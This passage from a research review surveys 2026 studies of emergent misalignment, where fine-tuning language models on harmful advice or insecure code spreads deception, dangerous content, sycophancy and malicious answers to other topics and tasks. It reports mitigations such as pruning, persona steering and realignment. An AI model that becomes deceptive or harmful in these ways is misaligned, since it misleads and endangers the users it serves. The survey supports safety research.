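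Using the same method to prune a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow bad advice. In most cases, pruning weights identified from one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another. But pruning the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, so a model's ability to write malware on request and its tendency to turn malicious after training on bad advice seem to have different causes.

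Training on harmful requests can also weaken refusals in areas the data did not cover. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on separate sets of 300 harmful examples. General harmful instructions weakened its refusals of malicious coding requests more than either of two sets of examples about code. After the general training, the model complied with 98.5% of the requests on one benchmark. The datasets may have differed in other ways, so this does not show that unrelated data is generally more damaging. As after harmless fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

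### How far the harm spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misbehavior after harmful training depended strongly on topic, whereas a model with a completely general bad persona would misbehave about equally often on every topic. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activation on the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, so distance probably predicts harm less well for any single prompt. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B. After training on wrong career advice, the model misbehaved most often on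 questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, but it also misbehaved on questions about everyday relationships.

The format of the examples mattered as well as the subject. When Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. Directions taken from models trained on advice were similar to one another but had little in common with those from models trained on code. In one case, removing the direction for insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

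Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation. When they told models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no correlation, on average, with the prompt's distance from the training data, compared with −0.75 for the models trained on insecure code. This is good evidence that training on insecure code doesn't make a model equally evil on every prompt, but weaker evidence against persona features, because a prompt close to the training data might activate such a feature more strongly than a distant one.

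*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four-cell test. It combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained a separate model on harmful examples from each of the 12 combinations, and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to a new topic with the same task than to a new task with the same topic. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved more on tutoring questions across topics than one trained on harmful criticism.

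Here the task is the action, and the topic is the closest thing to a target. Harm was strongest when the task stayed the same, but it usually spread to other tasks too. The models therefore seem to have learned a harmful action that carries over to new topics, along with some general misalignment. Harm spread especially well between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

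The researchers found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two equally valid answers, and they arbitrarily called one of them "misaligned". That answer was neither cruel nor dangerous, so harm can apparently follow the task without an evil persona. The change also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks that were difficult for it.

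An overall misalignment score can hide which kinds of harm have spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, leaving out test questions on the topic of the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

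the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, scores 0.425. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.083 |
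| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly more discriminatory or dangerous, which looks more like one learned act carried over to new targets than a generally bad persona. Ministral got worse on nearly every measure, but it lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached too little of its unusual architecture, in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention.

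The amount of spread can be predictable even when it is uneven. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice with many different settings. They compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate on another topic, $p_{\text{out}}$, and found that

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

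The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches rates near 0% and 100% so that the relationship becomes a straight line. A small slope $\beta$ means a large increase on the training topic brings only a small increase on another topic. For a given pair of topics, most models fell near the same line. For medicine and do-it-yourself projects, the line explained 97% of the variance. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67.

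Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line relating harm on the training topic to harm on other topics, so the harm spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Changing which layers were trained altered the slope. For models trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself projects, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, training the late layers therefore produced less harm on other topics for the same amount on the training topic. One possible reason is that a change in an early layer affects everything computed after it.

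Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Late-layer training therefore does not confine every behaviour, even when it works for unsafe advice.

The training method can also affect whether misalignment emerges. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that modify them, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with both methods. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. They suggest that a persona is a shortcut for reducing the training loss, and that this shortcut is less necessary when training can change the model more freely.

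Models can also become misaligned without the shortcut. Steering the model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%, and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller version of Qwen2.5. Steering along random directions caused no such increase. A developer who blocked the best-known cause of misalignment could therefore make the spread worse.

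Good behaviour seems to spread easily when a misaligned model is retrained. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to reverse the effects of training on insecure code, and Askin and colleagues found that good examples of almost any task on almost any topic were enough. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a very quick recovery that depended largely on differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

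### New topics, same victim

Most of these experiments change the topic without changing the victim. Bad tutoring and bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports all harm the person who asked for help. When the victim changes, the act changes too, as when a model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about the last column of the four-cell table and very little about the second, where the act stays the same and the victim is new.

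No published experiment appears to have trained a model to harm one group and then tested whether it would do the same to others. The results on topics don't show whether harm would spread this way. A model might treat medical and financial questions alike but still distinguish sharply between tenants and patients, just as models already value lives in some countries more than lives in others.

The missing experiment on whether learned harm spreads to new targets would need many groups of victims, because any two groups, such as tenants and patients, differ in more than one way. Each model would need a control model trained on honest replies to the same people, and the new questions would have to use the same format as the training examples. It would also help to use both LoRA and full fine-tuning, because a result from one method might not hold for the other.

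The closest test uses compassion instead of harm. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about compassion for animals. The documents never mentioned humans, but the model scored higher on compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions. We would expect this result if the model represents compassion separately from the animals it was trained to direct it towards.

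However, the documents repeatedly used phrases such as "sentient beings", which also covers humans, so the model may have learned a general principle instead of extending a lesson about animals to humans. The test of compassion towards humans had only 15 questions, and some of them were about other matters, such as seeking power. Even if kindness to animals spreads to people, cruelty may not spread in the same way.

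Studies of bias reduction do test groups that were left out of training, and their results are more mixed. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three models to treat men and women more fairly also reduced bias against most other groups overall. But on ambiguous questions, where the text did not give enough information to answer, all three models became more biased about physical appearance. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also reports that reducing one kind of bias sometimes reduced other kinds and sometimes increased them. The largest changes in both directions involved religion, but those scores were noisy because the test had few questions on religion.

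*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of training that helps one group and hurts another, which none of the four rows in the table predicts. Researchers fine-tuned Bielik-11B to answer survey questions more like the five groups it had matched worst, all of them American. Its match with all five improved, but its five worst matches were now all groups of elderly Chinese people. For one group of Chinese men aged 65 and over, the mismatch more than tripled. A check on only the five American groups would have missed this. The study measured how closely the model's answers resembled people's own, which is different from measuring harm.
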